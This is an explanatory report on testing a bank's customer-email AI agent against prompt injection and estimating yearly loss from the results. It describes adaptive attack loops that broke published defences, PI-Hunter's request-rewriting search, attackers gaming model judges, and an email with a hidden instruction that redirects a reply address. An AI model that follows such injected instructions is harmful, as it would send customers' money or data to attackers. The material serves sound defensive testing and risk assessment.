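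Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the team chose the type of attack it thought most likely to work and ran it with plenty of computing power. Two defences that add reminders or markers to the prompt had let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's static attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. It exceeded 90% against three of the four filters tested and reached 71% against PIGuard, the best of them.

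These figures are not forecasts for a bank. At least two of the defences target jailbreaks rather than injections. Those attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which an outsider emailing an agent can't. Nasr and colleagues also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks, which they considered less realistic, and they warn that their numbers aren't comparable between defences. Still, the study shows that a low score on a static test gave almost no indication of how a defence would do against someone trying to break it.

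Human attackers did better still. The team compared the two on a selection of scenarios, and the automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while the contest participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but a bank that can afford only automated tests should expect them to miss some vulnerabilities.

Work from 2026 also finds that adaptive attacks succeed more often than static ones, but it makes the size of the gap less certain. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static attack with the best adaptive attack on each defence it tests. On a small open model, Qwen3-4B, the average success rate rose from 21.7% with static attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On another, Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was only 11.5 percentage points. In Ma and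 colleagues' tests, PIGuard stopped every static attack, but the adaptive attacker got past it 28.0% of the time when the agent ran on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Nasr and colleagues reported 71% for the same filter, so the measured success rates against it range from 0% to 71%, depending on the attacker, the model and the tasks.

Newer models are still vulnerable to prompt injection. Wang and colleagues tried GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 as the agent's model in their consumer apps, and attacks on each succeeded more than 20% of the time. OpenAI's own automated attacker had succeeded against Luna in 2.94% of attempts. Part of that difference comes from how Wang and colleagues count attacks, since they refine each one before counting it.

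Limits on what the agent can do have held up better than attempts to recognise malicious text. Ma and colleagues tested four defences of this kind: CaMeL, DRIFT, Progent and ROPE. Even with the loosest requests, no more than 11% of attacks got past DRIFT, Progent or ROPE. Progent and ROPE reduced the share of tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. This is more hopeful than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that no defence they tested was both secure and useful, but they didn't test Progent or ROPE. Some of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* also built ROPE, so an outside test of it would be welcome. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about controls outside the model in general. Most of the evidence for these controls still comes from static attacks, as it did for filters and trained models before adaptive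 attacks broke them. There is no standard, independent way to test the controls against an attacker who knows how they work.

### How an automated search works

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a four-step loop. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them by what the agent does, selects the most promising, and updates its method before proposing more. People who write attacks by hand follow roughly the same steps.

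*PI-Hunter* (He, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses this loop differently. The program, developed largely at Google, assumes that hostile text is already in the agent's sources and searches for ordinary user requests that would expose it. It varies the request while keeping the attack fixed.

1. The program lists the agent's tools and the sources each one reads, and marks the risky ones, such as email, web pages and long documents.
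2. For each risky source, it writes a realistic request that should make the agent read it. It might ask the agent to check for unread messages and list what they say.
3. The agent carries out the requests while the program records what it retrieved, which tools it called and what it answered.
4. A language model reads the record for signs of injection. It looks for departures from the user's task, commands inside retrieved text, unusual tool calls and attempts at sensitive actions.
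5. The program rewrites the requests in light of what it found. It may ask for more items, a different date range or a different kind of record. It also revises its own rules for rewriting, and keeps those that have worked.
6. When it finds an injection, it blocks that source or text temporarily, so that the next rounds have to look elsewhere.

By default, PI-Hunter starts with five requests and runs for ten rounds. He et al. planted injections in two benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn, and compared PI-Hunter with an attacking agent that had no such structure. The main measure was recall, the share of planted items found. In AgentDojo runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro and the hardest type of injection, PI-Hunter found 83% of the compromised sources, compared with 26% for the unstructured agent. The gains levelled off after eight to ten rounds.

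In a separate comparison, starting with a request for each source exposed 48% of the compromised sources, while general requests exposed 19%. This is a good argument for the list of input paths in the bank's specification, since a tester who only chats with the agent will leave most of them untested.

The same figures are a reason to be cautious about clean results. In these runs, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, the program missed about half of the compromised sources even with no defence. With PIGuard on, it recovered the text of 19% of the planted injections and identified 30% of the compromised sources. The unstructured agent recovered no text and identified 15% of the sources, so a tester who used only that agent would have overestimated the filter's effectiveness.

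PI-Hunter shows where hostile text can get in and affect the agent, which is useful before a test, but it doesn't produce an attack success rate for the bank's result row. Some of its rewriting rules also go beyond normal use, for example by having the user tell the agent to give retrieved text priority over earlier instructions. An injection that surfaces only after such a request is weak evidence of the risk in normal use. PI-Hunter is better suited to an assistant that employees question freely than to the email agent, whose standing instruction hardly changes. The bank would have to vary the incoming customer emails instead, so that some cases lead the agent to read old messages and others to read payment references. He and colleagues haven't tried the program on live systems.

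### Judging whether an attack worked

For payments, the bank can use ordinary software to check the test ledger. Leaks are harder to detect, because a program can search the agent's replies for another customer's account number but will miss a balance that the agent has rounded or put into words. A false statement in the bank's name can take any form. In these cases, testers usually use another language model to judge from the record whether the attack succeeded.

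*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) gives some idea of how far to trust such a judge. Zhang wrote 100 attacks on customer-service chatbots in ten settings, including a bank and an airline, and tried them on five models. The attacks were direct, with the customer as the attacker, and the chatbots had no tools. Two models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored every reply from 0 to 5 for how far the chatbot complied, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful attack.

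Zhang grouped the attacks into five families of technique and ranked the families by success rate. The two judges' rankings had a correlation of 0.90, which is the value for five items when two neighbours swap places. The judges therefore agreed well about which techniques worked best, but they may not have agreed about individual replies. Both could count a quarter of the attacks in a family as successful and still disagree about which ones. A bank that wants to know whether a particular reply leaked data needs judges who agree about individual replies.

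Zhang also reports success rates adjusted for the setting and the model. The most successful family, which splits a request into harmless-looking pieces, has an adjusted rate of 25.4% with one judge and 27.1% with the other. The statistical model assumes that each judge is equally lenient with every family, so the families had to rank in the same order under both judges. The matching order is therefore not further evidence that the judges agree.

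The cut-off between success and failure can matter more than the choice of judge. In Tencent's test of DeepSeek Harness, the success rate under the model judge was 5.3% counting only full successes and 12.6% counting partial successes as well. Zhang advises anyone who publishes such figures to show how they change with the cut-off, report how often the judges agree, and check a sample by hand.

Judges can also fail on particular kinds of attack. The Claude judge sometimes refused to score attacks that contained encoded text. In Zhang's example the chatbot had also refused, so the attack had failed. Leaving such cases out would make encoded attacks look more successful than they were. According to the methods section of Zhang's paper, the missing scores were filled in by hand, but according to an appendix, the cases were left out of the main analysis.

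A more awkward problem is that the judge is a language model reading text that an attacker wrote. Zhang cites earlier research in which attackers inserted text that made a model judge prefer their answer. An adaptive attacker can also fool the judge without anyone intending it, because it keeps whatever scores well. Nasr and colleagues found that one of their automated attackers raised its score by repeating a string many times, which did not show that the defence was weak. They checked all their successful attacks by hand. The bank should also check a sample of the failed attacks, since a judge that misses leaks makes the agent look safer than it is.

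### How a test goes wrong

Testers should be most suspicious of a result of zero, because it can come from a weak attacker as easily as from a strong defence. Wang and colleagues tested the same agent with several models as the attacker. At least 50% of attacks succeeded with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3 or Claude Sonnet 5, but only 29% did with GPT-5.6 Luna, because its safety training made it refuse to write attacks. A bank that tested its agent with Luna would underestimate the risk, and would find out why only if someone read the attacker's log.

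Borrowed attacks can be too weak as well. Gray Swan released a free test kit with scenarios, a judging system and 95 attacks that had beaten an open model from Alibaba. It considered the attacks safe to publish because none had worked on any closed model it tested. The scenarios may well be useful to a bank, but the 95 attacks should almost always fail against one of those closed models, whatever filters the bank has bought. Attacks that have beaten a resistant model are a better starting point because they tend to work on weaker models too, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

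The simplest check is to run the same attacks with the safeguards off, or on a model known to be weak. If the attacks fail there too, the test doesn't show whether the safeguards work. Testers can also plot success against the number of rounds. If success is still rising when the test ends, a more patient attacker would have done better. Testers should keep the static attacks as well. Ma and colleagues required their adaptive attacker to write something different from the attacks it started with, and found that it sometimes did worse than the standard attack, especially against weak defences.

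Differences between a copy and the live agent usually show up in ordinary work. If the live agent resolves 80% of fee complaints and the copy resolves 50%, the copy is missing something, and an agent that can't do its job can't do much for an attacker either. When Wang and colleagues ran CaMeL on a set of command-line tasks, no attacks succeeded, but the agent didn't complete any of the tasks either. They also note that difficulties in delivering the attack text to the agent affected CaMeL's results, so its defenses may not fully explain why no attacks succeeded in the consumer apps.

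The supplier may also obstruct testing. If the contract forbids attacks on its service, the bank may have to test the bare model through a different account, without the supplier's filters or settings, and the results will be for a system the bank doesn't run. Even if the contract doesn't mention attacks, the supplier's abuse monitoring could cut off the test account partway through. Every later attack would then fail, and the log would show errors instead of the agent's replies. Before it signs, the bank should get written permission for the tests and a way to test the service as its staff will use it.

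Finally, a filter may do well because its maker trained it on the test. New attacks then succeed far more often than old ones, as with the trained model in Nasr and colleagues' study, where the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. They observe that defences reporting near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. The bank can protect its own test by withholding some attacks and tasks from the supplier, and by writing new ones each time it shares the old ones to get a weakness fixed.

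## Calculating risk from test results

Suppose the bank has attacked a copy of its email agent 300 times, and no payment to an attacker reached the test ledger. The risk officer wants to estimate the annual loss in dollars. She has to estimate a success rate from zero successes in 300 attempts, then multiply it by the number of attacks expected per year and the cost of each success. The test can't supply either of those last two numbers.

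### The upper limit after a clean test

A test in which every attack fails doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If one attack in a thousand works, a test of 300 attempts will still produce no successes about three times in four. Statisticians therefore report an upper limit, the highest success rate reasonably compatible with the result.

Call the chance that a single attempt succeeds *p*. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean test would have had only a 5% chance:

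$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$$

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

$$300 \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/300, or 1%. The same steps give a limit of about 3/*n* for any large number *n* of clean attempts, which statisticians call the rule of three. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 clean attempts. If one attempt succeeds, it needs about 4,700 in total.

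The 95% means that a bank using this method on many agents would set the limit too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the true rate is below 1%. The method also requires that the attempts be independent of one another and resemble the attacks the bank will face.

### When 300 attempts are worth ten

Given how often attack tools repeat themselves, the 300 attempts might be 30 versions each of 10 ideas. If the model resists a trick in one wording, it will probably resist the other 29 as well. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) adapts a correction from the social sciences for test items that come in groups like this. If the items in a group always score alike, each group counts as one observation. The bank would then have 10 trials, and the exact formula gives a limit of 26%:

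$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

The truth usually lies between 10 trials and 300. A standard approximation for the effective number of trials is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where *m* is the number of versions per idea and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 30 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the 300 attempts are worth about 77, and the limit is 3.8%. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, cites earlier work in which the corrected standard errors were more than three times the uncorrected ones. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, so a threefold increase leaves 300 attempts worth about 33, with a limit near 9%.

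A clean test gives no information about ρ. Every attempt has the same score, so the usual formula for the standard error gives zero, with or without the correction for groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such formulas for fewer than a few hundred items. For grouped items it favours a Bayesian method that models the groups, but this method requires an assumption about how alike the items in a group are. The bank could estimate ρ from its runs with the safeguards off, if some of those attacks worked, but ρ may differ with the safeguards on.

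### Repeated attempts

As in the example of the two test teams, a 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% over 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Developers' figures show how far real attacks depart from this formula. VentureBeat compared four developers' documents in mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how success rates rose with the number of attempts. The table compares the reported success rates for multiple attempts with the rates we would expect from the single-attempt figures if attempts were independent. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. The Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 rows are for models without extra safeguards.

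| Model and test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Rate if independent | Reported rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |
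| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |
| Claude Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

Assuming that attempts are independent overstates the attacker's chances in every row, usually by more as the number of attempts increases. Under the formula, attackers would have reached a 78.6% chance of success against Opus 4.6 after eight attempts, but they needed 200.

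The last row shows why. The attacker made 2,800 attempts, 200 in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. The success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, so the 0.54% average doesn't match the rate in any of them. The bank's agent could have a similar weak spot, such as refund requests with an attachment, and an attacker who found it could expect roughly one success in every 13 emails.

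Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turn this explanation into a formula. They studied jailbreaks, but the statistics carry over. Each target has its own fixed chance of falling to a single attempt, and those chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of targets that fall at least once is approximately

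$$\text{ASR}(N) \approx 1 - C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* and α depend on how the chances are spread. If many targets are very hard to break, α is small and the curve rises slowly. Under independence, the share of unbroken targets would shrink exponentially.

If testers already know the rate after *n* attempts, they can estimate the rate after *N* without knowing *C*:

$$1-\text{ASR}(N) \approx \bigl(1-\text{ASR}(n)\bigr)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

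The published rates for Opus 4.5 at 10 and 100 attempts imply an α of about 0.25, so each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the share of unbroken targets to about 56% of its previous level. At that rate, attackers would succeed against about 79% of targets within 1,000 attempts. Two points are too few to check the fit, so this only illustrates the method. Feng and colleagues, who had far more data, used 100 attempts per target to predict success rates at 1,000 attempts. Their average error was less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

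They also found that one attack method did worse than another on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but overtook it by the fifteenth. A bank that compares attacks or defences by single attempts could therefore rank them wrongly. Good planning can make it feasible to test more attempts. In a simulation with 159 targets, 50 attempts per target gave almost as precise an estimate of α as 1,000, so testers with a fixed budget often do better to add more targets than more attempts.

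The grouping of attempts also affects how to read a clean result. Anthropic's clean browser result for Opus 5, with its strongest safeguards on, came from 10 attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Counting all 1,290 attempts as independent gives an upper limit of 0.23%, while counting each scenario once gives 2.3%.

### From success rate to yearly loss

The expected yearly loss is the number of attack emails *F*, times the share that work *p*, times the loss from each success *L*:

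$$\text{expected loss} = F \times p \times L$$

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack emails a year | 20 or 2,000 | Assumed, without data |
| Share that work | At most 1% | Upper limit from 300 clean attempts, assuming independence and realistic attacks |
| Loss per success | $5,000 | The payment limit, assuming one maximum payment per success and no recovery |

The expected loss is at most $1,000 with 20 attack emails a year, and at most $100,000 with 2,000, which is still only one email in a hundred. The next table shows how this maximum changes with the test result and the number of attacks.

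| Test result | Upper limit on *p* | 20 attacks a year | 200 attacks | 2,000 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 clean attempts, worth 10 trials | 26% | $26,000 | $260,000 | $2,600,000 |
| 300 clean independent attempts | 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 3,000 clean independent attempts | 0.1% | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |

The figures in the table range from $100 to $2.6 million for the same agent, although no attack succeeded in any test. More testing can narrow the differences between rows, but narrowing those between columns requires data about attackers.

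These are all upper limits on an average, and the true figure may be much lower. An officer who entered $100,000 in the risk register as a forecast would be mistaking a clean test for evidence of losses.

### Losses the sum leaves out

An average loss of $1,000 a year can come from infrequent, larger losses. If each of 20 emails a year independently has a 1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss, the bank loses nothing in 82% of years and $5,000 or more in the rest.

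The difference is greater when failures happen together. Suppose all 2,000 attack emails use the same trick, and there is a 1% chance that the trick works on this agent. The expected loss is still $100,000, but the bank has a 99% chance of losing nothing and a 1% chance of losing $10 million, unless someone stops the agent first. Such a trick is plausible because every copy of the agent has the same model and instructions. The bank's specification also sets no limit on the number of payments, so even one email could cost more than $5,000. A daily limit enforced by the payment system would cap both losses, and the officer could state that cap without knowing how often attacks succeed.

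Leaked records need a separate calculation, because the 1% limit came from attempts to trigger payments. Suppose a test for leaks gave the same limit, and that any leak, however small, cost $500,000 in lawyers, investigators and letters to customers. Twenty attack emails a year would then produce an expected loss of up to $100,000 from leaks, a hundred times the figure for payments.

Fines fit the formula badly because they aren't proportional to the number of successful emails. A regulator may fine the bank for weak controls or missing records after one incident, and impose no fine after another. Customers may also leave after a leak that cost none of them any money. The bank can estimate these losses using scenarios, each with its own likelihood and cost, but it can't calculate them from the test results.

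The multiplication also treats the number of attacks and their success rate as unrelated. An attacker whose first email produces $5,000 will send more emails, and may tell others. A weakness that raises *p* is therefore likely to raise *F* too.

### Why nobody knows how many attacks arrive

The bank could run a detector on last year's mail to find injected instructions, but false alarms could far outnumber the real attacks, as they would with a filter on live mail. Someone would have to read every flagged email, and would still miss any attack the detector didn't flag.

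Successful attacks are also difficult to detect. A hijacked payment may look like an ordinary refund in the bank's records, because the agent used its own credentials and a permitted tool. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports on a May 2026 workshop where more than 400 participants discussed AI incidents. They warned that traditional monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may not capture prompt injection. They also noted that incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system can produce different output under similar conditions. A separate NIST report (2026) on monitoring AI systems in use records repeated calls for guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

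Firms that do find an attack have little reason to publish it. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out that each company holds the only record of how agents have behaved inside it. The piece urges firms to publish their near misses and warns that they often keep logs for only 90 days, so the evidence may disappear before anyone knows to look for it.

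Even complete records of past attacks might predict future attacks poorly, because attackers respond to what they can gain. Apostol Vassilev, a NIST security expert quoted by the security vendor Tanium, attributed the scarcity of attacks in 2025 to the small number of agents in serious use. He expected attackers to turn to prompt injection as companies deployed more of them. An insurer can estimate future house fires from past ones because fires don't become more common as houses become more valuable.

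### What the incident records contain

Vulnerability databases, such as the one that lists EchoLeak, record flaws in products but don't count how many people try to exploit them.

Even a complete collection of reported AI incidents would give the bank only the number of known failures. The bank also needs the number of attempts and the number of agents exposed to them. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, presented an analysis of 169 AI incidents alongside a list of intentional and unintentional failures, but the analysis dates from 2021, before prompt injection had a name.

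Some researchers count hostile material before it reaches anyone. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites 824 malicious add-ons among about 10,700 in one marketplace for AI agents, or nearly 8%. That is a good reason to check add-ons before installing them, but the bank can't use this figure to estimate what share of its email is hostile.

The largest count of injections in this group comes from the public web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches to exclude tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages in the general web crawl, about eight pages per million. Two other search services brought the total to 15,387.

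Few of these injections resembled an attack on a bank. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense. The aim of 4,093 was to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and 3,096 were meant to expose automated visitors. (An injection could belong to more than one group.) Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or a system's private instructions, and 157 to make it run harmful commands. Both of these last two groups mainly targeted customer-support agents, however, and the bank's agent is similar.

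The injections were also repetitive. 54 templates covered 95% of them, and the most common template appeared 3,504 times. The researchers tested their effect in 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages. Smaller models obeyed the injections up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

At the rate found in those web pages, the bank would receive fewer than two injections a year by email, but there is no good reason to expect the same rate in email. Website owners write most web injections for any crawler that visits, whereas someone who emails the bank has chosen a target that can pay. The search also relied on known phrases, so it would miss an attack written to look like an ordinary refund request. The study is good evidence that injections exist outside laboratories and that most are crude,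 but it is consistent with the bank receiving either 20 or 2,000 attack emails a year.

### Hijacked payments and the October 2026 definition

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents with AI agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents, but deployers can use them too. They define an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence). According to the National Law Review, an event only counts as one if an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures.

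According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, an action counts as uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. Prompt injection therefore falls outside the definition. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions, so a $5,000 payment to a stranger could count if the bank's agent decided to make it by itself, but not if the agent was following instructions in an email.

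The distinction is reasonable because the agencies wanted a category for agents that go beyond their task without an attacker, and security teams already have procedures for attacks. In May, NIST had proposed two broad categories of AI incident, one for systems under attack and one for misuse or malfunction. A hijacked payment fits the first. NIST is considering separate guidance for each category, but its plan sets no deadlines, as MeriTalk reports.

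The definition still affects which incidents can be counted. The practices ask organisations to share control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency. If they do, those agencies will have a record of agents that misbehaved without an attacker, while cases of hijacked agents will remain scattered among other cybersecurity reports. TechRadar's contributor, who calls the exclusion of hijacked agents a blind spot, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. No comparable count exists for prompt injections against deployers.

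Without a log of what the agent read, investigators may also be unable to tell a hijacked payment from a mistake.

### An opponent who chooses the next attack

Better records would help to estimate *F*, but the estimate of *p* has a more fundamental problem. The rule of three assumes that future attacks are random draws from the collection that the testers used. That is reasonable in a factory, where the next light bulb comes off the same production line as the last 300. But an attacker doesn't choose at random, and has good reason to look for attacks that the testers left out.

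An upper limit calculated from tests with fixed injections can be correct for those injections but useless as a limit on what an attacker could do by revising them. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested fixed injections against browser agents on 1,024 tasks, and those against GPT-5.5 succeeded on five (0.49%). If the tasks are treated as independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1%. When an attacker could revise each injection, with up to 64 attempts per task, the success rate was 65%. It was 29% for goals that required changing something in an application, which are closer to a payment.

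One reply is that testers can learn about rare failures from attacks that didn't work. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the chance that each test query produces a harmful answer, even if that chance is tiny. They obtain it by running the query many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to its own words. They convert each probability *p* to a score,

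$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and take the ten highest scores in the test. Among the most dangerous queries, the logarithm of a query's rarity follows roughly a straight line when plotted against its score. The researchers extend the line to estimate how dangerous the worst query will be among many more than they tested.

Forecasts of misuse that used 900 queries to estimate the risk among 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. For the bank, an error of that size could turn an expected loss of $10,000 into $1,000 or $100,000. Forecasts for the single worst query were too low 34% of the time. The bank may also be unable to see a commercial model's probabilities, in which case it would have to pay for many repeated runs.

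The method helps with scale, since an agent that reads 200,000 emails will encounter rarer cases than a test of 300 would include. It doesn't resolve the objection, because Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same distribution and that the adversary doesn't adapt. Feng and colleagues also warn that their fitted values are specific to one combination of attacker, model and judge.

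A more useful reply is to state which attacker the limit covers, and to count attackers instead of emails. Anthropic describes the attacker in its adaptive tests as deliberately stronger than a real one. The test attacker can practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts, whereas an outsider usually doesn't know the deployment and risks detection with every try. If the test attacker rarely succeeds, weaker ones should do no better. This argument holds without a random sample of future attacks, but only if the test attacker is as strong as claimed. In Anthropic's coding test, the attacker had trained against earlier models and then attacked Opus 5, so an attacker that had trained against Opus 5 itself might have done better.

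The bank can apply this to its own specification. Suppose 30 testers work separately, each with 100 emails and permission to change the attack after every reply, and none of them obtains a payment. They have sent 3,000 emails, but the bank has only 30 trials of whether such an attacker can succeed. The upper limit on the chance of success is 9.5% per attacker. If 20 attackers of similar skill target the bank each year and each success costs $5,000, the expected annual loss is at most $9,500. Applying the rule of three to the 3,000 emails would give a limit of 0.1% per email, and the expected loss from 20 attackers sending 100 emails each would appear to be at most $10,000. The two totals are close because both are calculated from the same test, which had no successes, and the same volume of attacks. But the limit per email assumes that the emails are independent, while the limit per attacker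 allows for attackers who learn from every reply. The limit per attacker still applies only to attackers no better than the 30 testers, facing the same version of the agent.

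## Deciding whether to accept, restrict, insure or refuse

The risk officer can accept the agent's risk, restrict the agent to reduce the risk, pay an insurer to cover part of it, or refuse to run the agent. Her estimates of the yearly loss range from $100 to $2.6 million.

### Two ways to get the decision wrong

Suppose two officers see that an agent resisted all 300 attack attempts in a test. The first approves the agent on that basis. The second suspects that the attempts repeated ten ideas, assumes 2,000 attack emails a year, arrives at the $2.6 million limit and refuses. Both readings of the test are defensible, but the second officer has rejected a useful tool if the agent would have lost the bank $1,000 a year, and the first has approved an unsafe one if an attacker finds a trick the testers missed.

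The officer also has a personal incentive to refuse. Any loss from an agent she approved will be traced to her, but nobody records the savings missed when she refuses one. The department that wants the agent has the opposite incentive. If the risk estimate is weak, each side can pick the figure that suits it.

Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) argue in *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* that, without mature frameworks, adoption across the economy will either stall from too much caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a disruptive correction. They wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in reply to NIST's request for ideas on agent security.

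The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, asked security chiefs in defence, energy, health, finance and IT what was failing as their organisations adopted AI. Larry Clinton, the group's president, said organisations in all five sectors were adopting AI faster than they were putting governance in place. In one sector, even a well-funded programme with review boards reportedly couldn't keep up. The study isn't specific to prompt injection. The alliance also used AI tools to find where the five sector reports agreed, which may have overstated the agreement.

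Documented cases are also skewed towards approvals that went wrong, since these can leave a public record. Organisations were running Copilot when researchers found EchoLeak, although no customer was harmed. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites two failures that involved no attacker. New York City's official chatbot gave ten journalists different, incorrect answers to the same question, and a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. A refused agent leaves no such record, because nobody finds out whether it would have been safe. NIST's request in the Federal Register (2026) warns that security problems could hold back adoption, but that is a general concern, not a case of an organisation wrongly refusing an agent.

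A weak estimate also makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard was worth buying. Suppose the bank pays $50,000 a year for a filter. Three of 300 attacks worked before the purchase, and none of 300 worked afterwards. If the filter did nothing, all three successes would still fall in the first batch about one time in eight. Even if the filter really cut the success rate from 1% to 0.1%, the savings would depend on how many attack emails arrive each year, which the officer doesn't know. If each successful attack triggers a $5,000 payment, the filter would save $900 a year with 20 attack emails and $90,000 with 2,000.

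### Assuming that the attack works

Organisations can plan without the missing estimate by assuming that an attack will succeed. David C advises designers to plan as if the attacker held the agent's tools. Hayum and colleagues similarly advise organisations to ask, for any agent that reads untrusted material, what could happen if someone had already hijacked it. For example, a hospital agent might send out patients' records, or a purchasing agent might accept grossly inflated prices.

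This view is popular. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 substantive comments that NIST received. Several companies, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, argued for at least one deterministic layer of enforcement outside the model. CrowdStrike sells security products, so its support is unsurprising. The most common recommendation combined narrow permissions, isolation and monitoring. The AI INSIGHT Act, a bill before the US Congress, would similarly let federal civilian agencies restrict each AI agent to the access its job requires and shut it off, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

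There is less agreement on how to set the permissions. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026) lists the granting of tool access among the significant gaps in guidance. For the bank, a reasonable set might be:

- The account lookup opens only the account linked to the sender's registered email address, and replies go only to that address.
- Refunds go only to the account that the bank originally charged.
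- A refund above $200 waits for a person's approval.
- The payment system refuses to send more than $10,000 of the agent's refunds in a day.

If ordinary software enforces these limits correctly, a stranger can't receive a payment or read a customer's record, whatever instructions the email contains. A customer could still try to talk the agent into a refund she isn't owed, and someone who has taken over her mailbox could read any record she can.

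The officer can now calculate the largest possible loss without knowing the attack success rate. If staff check the agent's refunds every working morning, an attack that starts after Friday's check could run for four days over a long weekend and cost $40,000.

### The Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a simpler test called the Agents Rule of Two. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate with the outside. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run unsupervised. Meta's list resembles Willison's dangerous combination, but its third property covers any action, not only ways to send data out.

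The bank's original agent has all three properties. It has to read strangers' emails because its job is to answer them, and it can't answer most of them without looking at an account. The bank could remove the third property by having the agent only draft replies and refunds, but the bank would then have to pay staff to send them.

An officer can apply the rule in an afternoon, before anyone builds or tests anything. But an agent that passes isn't necessarily safe. One that reads strangers' emails and replies from the bank's address can make a false promise in the bank's name without touching private data. The rule also treats every agent with all three properties alike, whether it can pay out $20 or $20 million.

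### Separating untrusted text from actions

Hayum and colleagues explain a design that splits the agent into two models. The planner model receives only the trusted request and turns it into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside text. The second model then reads that text and fills in the details the program needs, but it can't add or reorder steps.

They also show where this fails. A user asks the agent to read Bob's email and reply that she will attend his meeting. The email contains a hidden instruction to use a different address. The steps stay the same (read, write, send), but the second model has to extract Bob's address from the email and extracts the attacker's instead.

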